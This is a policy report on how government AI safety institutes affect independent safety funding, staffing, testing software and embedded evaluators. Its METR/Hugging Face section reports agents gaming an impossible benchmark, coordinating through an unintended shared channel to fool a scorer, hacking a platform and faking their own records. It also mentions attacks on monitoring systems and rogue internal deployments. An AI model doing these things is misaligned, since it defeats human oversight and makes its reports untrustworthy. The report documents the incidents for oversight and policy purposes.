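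- **Who the donors are.** Andreoni and Payne's results suggest that ordinary donors either don't notice changes in a charity's grants or don't mind them. AI safety depends on a few foundations whose staff probably know what AISI does. They could react more strongly, either by leaving a subject to AISI or by paying for whatever it neglects.
- **The subject.** IZA World of Labor cites a comparison of 19 countries in which private giving tended to rise with government spending, particularly in research, education and the environment. That is encouraging, but countries that value research may simply spend more on it both publicly and privately.

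None of the figures can therefore simply stand in for c.

### AISI's grants

AISI gives money to outside researchers through three programmes, and could crowd in independent work this way.

| Programme | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI failures and misuse | 20 projects, up to £200,000 each |
| Challenge Fund, opened March 2025 | Safeguards, cyberattacks, misuse and other security questions | £50,000 to £200,000 per project |
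| Alignment Project, launched July 2025 | Keeping AI systems under human control | £27 million for 60 projects, up to £1 million each |

The Alignment Project is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. AISI asked applicants how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if the systems try to, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) reported initial funding of just over £15 million, which grew when more partners joined. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Only about one in 13 succeeded, which suggests that many researchers wanted to work on alignment but lacked the money. The recipients include LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the independent group Redwood Research, is among the experts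 who endorse the project on AISI's website.

Other funders contributed part of the £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's project seems to have attracted new money to safety work, but some of the funding might otherwise have gone directly to independent groups. This could be true of the contribution from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. The funders have not published enough about their shares to show how much of the total was new.

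Some company money may also have moved from one fund to another. The decline of the AI Safety Fund probably has little to do with AISI, though, because the fund had already spent most of its money. The leading developers and some philanthropists set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, and it paid for work by groups such as SecureBio, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It made no new awards between January and October 2026 and appears to be winding down.

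AISI has tried to guard against displacement in the Challenge Fund. AISI's *Grants* asks applicants for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because applicants know more than AISI about their other options and have an incentive to say they have none. The fund also normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers meet agreed milestones. A small non-profit therefore needs other money to start, which makes it less likely to stop fundraising.

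The Alignment Project also shows how government funding can shrink after others have come to rely on it. In February 2026 AISI said applications for the next round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants. If a foundation had left alignment grants to AISI because of the February announcement, nobody would have filled the gap.

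Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its most important asset and funding research could overstretch them. They would therefore not want it to expand its grants.

The American equivalent is AI Forge, which two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run with the US centre. It offers about $1.5 million for a year's research on subjects such as interpretability and control. Only American universities can apply, so it does little directly for independent non-profits.

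### Private giving has grown

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform for charitable grants, shows most AI safety donors planning to give much more. One would expect them to give less if they thought governments had taken over the problem.

| Funder | Who pays or runs it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
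| OpenAI Foundation | The non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | An adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | About $15 million | $40 million |

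These numbers are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, Longview has removed the page that gave its $200 million target, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the few funders that publish totals going back to AISI's first year. It organised $33 million of giving in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, and the total nearly doubled in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is older, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work.

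The growth rules out a general retreat by donors, but not some crowding out, because giving might have grown even faster without the institutes. AISI's budget is about $80 million a year. Even if each dollar of it displaced 73 cents, as in the American charity study, the loss would be about $58 million. That is roughly a tenth of what the funders in Manifund's digest gave in 2025, and it could easily go unnoticed amid the recent growth. The same calculation for the US centre, which has $10 million a year, gives about $7 million, so the centre is too small to displace much money whatever Lutnick and his successors do to its remit.

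### Free testing software

AISI's most visible contribution to independent testers is Inspect, software for running tests on AI models, scoring the answers and keeping detailed records. AISI released it as free, open-source software in May 2024. According to AISI, more than 240 people had contributed by June 2026, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made tests. Arcadia Impact has maintained the collection under contract to AISI.

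Two of the main independent testers have dropped their own software for Inspect. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then decided to build all its new tests with it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated effort among the advantages. METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023 but has now moved to Inspect for its best-known measurement, the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

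This is crowding out in a narrow sense, since a government product replaced two independent ones. But Apollo and METR still do their own tests, and their engineers can spend the time they save on other work. In the model, c is probably negative here.

The drawback is that more testers now depend on the same software. METR (2026) compared Vivaria and Inspect on five models before it switched from Vivaria to Inspect. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria, probably because the two systems prompt models differently. The other three showed no significant difference, and METR considered the overall effect small. METR could only discover these differences because two independent systems existed. If everyone uses Inspect, a fault in it could affect government and independent results at once.

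Independent testers would also need a new maintainer for Inspect if ministers stopped paying for it, but they would keep the existing code. METR already contributes to that code and has built its own platform on top of it. In June 2026 AISI published an engineering guide to the rest of its testing system, including how it contains untrusted software, which makes outside testers less dependent on AISI's staff.

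### Competition for researchers

Government institutes may crowd out independent safety work mainly by hiring its staff, because skilled people seem scarcer than money. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving called for founders of new AI safety organisations, with funding that can exceed $200 million for the largest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that "limited capacity" may force METR to skip some models entirely. If a few more people left METR for government jobs, it would have to skip more models.

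The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its senior staff include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hiring from the companies does not reduce independent work, and may increase the total amount of work on risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top specialists into government although it pays less than private employers. This suggests that it attracts people who will accept lower pay to work on a public problem, and non-profits probably want the same people.

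People have moved in both directions between government institutes and independent organisations. In 2024 the US institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began. METR has continued testing without him, but few people in this small field have his experience. In the other direction, JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, now also runs an outside organisation, Meridian Labs.

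Independent organisations also lose these people to employers outside government. In July 2026 the head of AI safety science at Schmidt Sciences, a research foundation, left for the OpenAI Foundation. But more people are entering the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, helps people to change careers and has made nearly 1,300 small grants for AI safety and biosecurity, almost all of them in 2026. Newcomers will eventually make it easier for non-profits to replace staff who leave for an institute, but they cannot replace a senior researcher straight away.

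Cavanaugh and Camilleri also describe a British "ecosystem" of organisations that has grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit, including Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the technology firm Faculty. They estimate that it accounts for 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. This is weak evidence of crowding in, because the Centre for the Governance of AI and Faculty are older than AISI, and the figures are for a commercial industry that checks AI systems of every kind.

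### Testing time and political attention

The clearest sign that independent testers may have to wait behind governments for access to models is the 30-day government review in President Trump's June order, which could leave them less time to test before a launch. But nobody has shown that a company turned an independent group away because of the review. In September, the White House told developers to make AISI wait, but AISI is another government's institute rather than an independent group.

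Governments have also brought in independent testers. AISI's predecessor and the US centre have both worked with METR. The outside auditors promised in the September accord could give independent groups another way to take part.

A study of American state lotteries, reported in IZA World of Labor, found that private gifts to education fell by 8% where states used lottery revenue to support it, partly because of advertising about the lottery's contribution. A well-known institute could similarly reassure legislators and so reduce their attention to AI safety, whatever its staff are doing. This is another reason c might stay high while s falls.

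Politicians in both countries have been quicker to back a testing institute than to impose duties on developers, which partly fits this worry. But British ministers had other reasons to delay their bill, and in Congress different committees handled the two subjects. The November letter from AISI's directors is evidence for the opposite effect, because Andy Burnham read it to MPs and then called for international rules. The same letter from a campaign group would probably have had less success.

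### What nobody has measured

No institute has published the share of its budget that goes to catastrophic risk. No one has asked the main foundations whether an institute changed what they fund, or counted how many institute staff would otherwise have worked for an independent group. There is no public record of how companies divide their testing time between governments and other outside testers. The effect on legislators' attention may be the hardest to measure, because legislators rarely explain why they didn't act.

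AISI's blog is a crude guide to s. Of its 40 single-risk posts since the renaming, 29 are about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. If spending followed the same pattern, which is a generous assumption, s would be about 0.7. With a displacement rate of 73%, as in Andreoni and Payne's study, AISI would have almost no net effect. With the slight crowding-in that the 2017 review found in non-experimental studies, it would add about £47 million a year.

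## How have independent safety organisations responded?

Independent safety organisations (research groups and non-profits outside government and the AI developers) have kept working with the institutes while looking for other ways to influence the companies. The biggest change came in autumn 2026, when METR and Apollo Research agreed to place staff inside developers to study how those companies train and use their models. This fills a gap because AISI and the US centre mostly examine models close to release. But it needs the companies' consent, and groups that want to compel developers have had to look to American states and the EU.

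### Adopting official language

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy" on 2 November 2026, weeks after President Trump told federal agencies to use the term. It is not a safety organisation, but its choice of name is a useful comparison. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways, and advises this administration and later ones not to use it for every algorithm. Trump's order uses it roughly that broadly.

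He can now raise loss of control in terms the White House likes. In his announcement, he describes AI that automates its own research, which Howard Lutnick had left out of the US centre's remit, as a matter of "national readiness". He also warns about untested agents with "secret loyalties" on government systems.

Safety researchers had made a milder version of this choice in 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, promoted a memo asking the White House to include "assurance and security" research in its forthcoming AI Action Plan, according to IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*.

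Adopting security vocabulary may get a group a hearing, but it does not itself govern catastrophic risk. The danger is that the vocabulary begins to determine which risks the group raises. Hammond's agents with secret loyalties might betray the government. The opposite risk, that a government uses obedient agents to entrench itself, is hard to raise in language designed for protecting the state. This narrowing is the most realistic form of capture by a security agenda, and it could happen without anyone in government asking for it.

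### Working with the institutes, and lobbying for them

In February 2024 the Federation of American Scientists joined the US institute's research consortium, along with more than 200 other organisations (*FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium*, 2024). That September, METR suggested that the institute's draft guidance on misuse include more advice on drawing out a model's abilities and on building robust safeguards.

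Both gained a chance to influence standards, which the government was already working on. Outside advice is valuable there, but it adds to the state's work rather than filling a gap. Advising also ties a group's effort to a body whose priorities a minister can change. Partnership did not stop the Federation's Caroline Siegel Singh from openly questioning the centre's closeness to the White House in November 2026.

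Other groups have lobbied Congress to protect the institute. The Center for AI Policy endorsed a 2024 bill, which lapsed, that would have established the institute in law. Such lobbying could preserve the government's ability to test models, though it involves no testing itself. By 2026, it also meant defending a centre that White House officials had reportedly told to stop publishing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation took a narrower approach in September 2026, publishing the letter in which 28 groups asked Trump to release the secret framework for reviewing models. In August, the free-market Cato Institute (2026) had complained that independent scholars could not check what happened in those reviews. Releasing the framework would help every outside group, whatever its view of regulation.

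### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack

METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best example of an outside group doing work that no government had done in public. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into the platform, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company over three visits.

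METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a faulty test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

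Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags. But they expected the scoring system to read their records and disqualify any agent that had got a flag the wrong way, so they divided up the work of fooling it. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments.

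The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for clues about the scorer. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to evade.

Publishing these details is useful because they suggest that developers should check their tests for impossible tasks and watch for improvised communication between agents. The investigators also found, although only in small trials, that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts, which matters to any company that relies on such records to supervise its agents.

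OpenAI set the conditions of METR's investigation. It chose the dates the investigators could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope, so METR could not judge whether they were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

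The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

The investigators admitted in a footnote that knowing their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. This is the best evidence for the objection that access makes evaluators less candid. Readers can't tell which passages the concern affected, but they know the pressure existed. AISI has not disclosed as much about its own dealings with developers.

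The other main weakness is that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

METR had no legal power and a narrower view than the European AI Office, which began asking its own questions at about the same time, but METR published an account six weeks after the attack. Of the five functions, the account mainly served that of warning, and METR's president, Chris Painter, repeated the warning in written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. METR has since begun to investigate Anthropic's incidents too, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

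METR had also published a warning in May, two months before the hack. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control, but could not yet make them very robust.

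### Evaluators inside the companies

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no test before a public launch would have caught them. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) concludes from this that outsiders have to see earlier stages of development. A dangerous model could do harm inside a company long before launch, for instance by corrupting its successor. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its agents, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model.

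In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR described in October, also found vulnerabilities.

In September Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The two companies then offered different terms.

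| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | No approval needed; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Less than METR's | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; selected models, data and records | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
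| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model and records from the run | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models | Its own report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

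METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what the evaluators understand and what the company knows. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval. If Anthropic removes something, METR can describe what kind of information it was and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

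OpenAI's terms, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI vets the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. The terms also ban publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because a model of that kind carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. However, Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused.

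Apollo Research must also involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in the same report that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

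These rules matter more because OpenAI fired three employees in October, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI disputes their account, and no public evidence settles it. Even so, the firings may make other employees hesitate to volunteer concerns to assessors, and such conversations were supposed to be the point of having assessors work on site.

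OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That reply is fair but incomplete. Mowshowitz thinks the promise was broken, but he is glad that credible groups are doing the work even though nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. Such explanations at least let readers see where a report is weak.

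Payment is a separate problem. METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so a non-profit can now do this work at some scale on donations. But the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

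The science is also immature. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research saying it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the test settings. An embedded team might therefore reassure people more than its methods justify.

Still, this strategy does the most to fill a gap in testing safeguards and alignment. AISI has studied whether models would sabotage safety research, but no government has a permanent team inside a developer, and the US centre has published little on the subject. If these groups instead measured how well a new model hacks, they would largely repeat AISI's work.

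### Who should choose the auditor?

AI companies currently choose their own evaluators. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from companies that chose to take part. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so that companies could not reward friendly auditors with more work.

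Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight to a government tester because they think federal agencies are losing their independence. They cite the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. They expect partisan influence on agencies to grow.

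A federal clearinghouse would face the same influence, and it needs an act of Congress. It would still be somewhat harder to sway, because an official who disliked a result would have to pressure a private auditor instead of instructing an employee. The optional fees are a bigger weakness, since a careless developer could stay out.

Other groups are working on the missing standards. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI argues in its founding framework that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. The framework defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Another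 organisation, Fathom, urges Congress in its *Congressional Briefing* to support a market in private checks.

Shared standards for auditing companies would fill a gap, since the auditors promised in the September accord have none. But the firms that hope to sell audits have an interest in how demanding those standards are, and their customers may prefer easy ones.

### States and the EU

Companies can refuse outside auditors unless the law requires them to accept one. A SecureBio staff member made this point when developers rarely used outside testers. Commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, the staff member hoped that the US government would require companies to accept groups like SecureBio.

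With no federal requirement expected, AVERI endorsed an Illinois bill that became law on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Garcia and Siegel Singh also cite laws in California, New York and Connecticut as reasons to expect more demand for evaluation.

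These laws let independent groups require something of developers, the one function that the institutes' founders withheld. State governments can also act after an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face hack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

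Congress could override the states, as Jay Obernolte's June draft would have done. Groups that had spent two years on state bills would then have little to show for it. Compliance audits are also limited by the quality of the rules they check, and the Illinois audits are still more than a year away.

Safety organisations have a similar opening in Europe. AVERI notes that the EU's Code of Practice already obliges signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The three groups that wrote to EU leaders in November are pressing the AI Office to enforce such rules, which looks like a good use of their small staffs.

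### Appealing to the public

The Future of Life Institute has asked for limits on AI development itself. Its March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. ControlAI's campaign in Britain follows the same strategy.

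These groups give up working inside companies but can speak freely about all of them. They also ask whether anyone should build much more capable systems, which is outside the institutes' remit. METR and Apollo can show that a company's monitoring is weak, but their agreements do not cover whether the company should be training the model.

It is hard to show that the campaigns have changed much. No leading developer paused in 2023. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, but CNBC links this to researchers who had left his company and spoken publicly about existential threats. Campaigners may have made it easier to voice such warnings and for politicians to take them up, but nobody can measure that. Officials and companies may also dismiss a group that wants a ban, even when it is right about a particular model.

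### What outsiders cannot do

An outside group can't compel anyone and, as Josh Gottheimer objects, lacks security clearances. His objection is strongest on weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. Some private contractors hold clearances, but the government decides who gets them, and a non-profit that depended on them would have to worry about offending officials as well as companies.

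Testers also need to protect sensitive material. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. AISI also had an incident in July, but a small non-profit has fewer people than a government institute to guard its systems.

The objection about security clearances is weaker for loss of control. The evidence consists mostly of training records, transcripts and conversations with engineers, which companies control but which are not classified. The institutes also need a company's consent to see this evidence, so METR's position inside Anthropic may be better than either institute's.

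That position depends on the goodwill of Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR now works at both. If one company ended its agreement after a harsh report, METR would lose its access to that company's models, and the other company might become more cautious about what it shared. From 2028, Illinois will at least require the largest developers to have some kind of auditor, though they won't have to choose METR.
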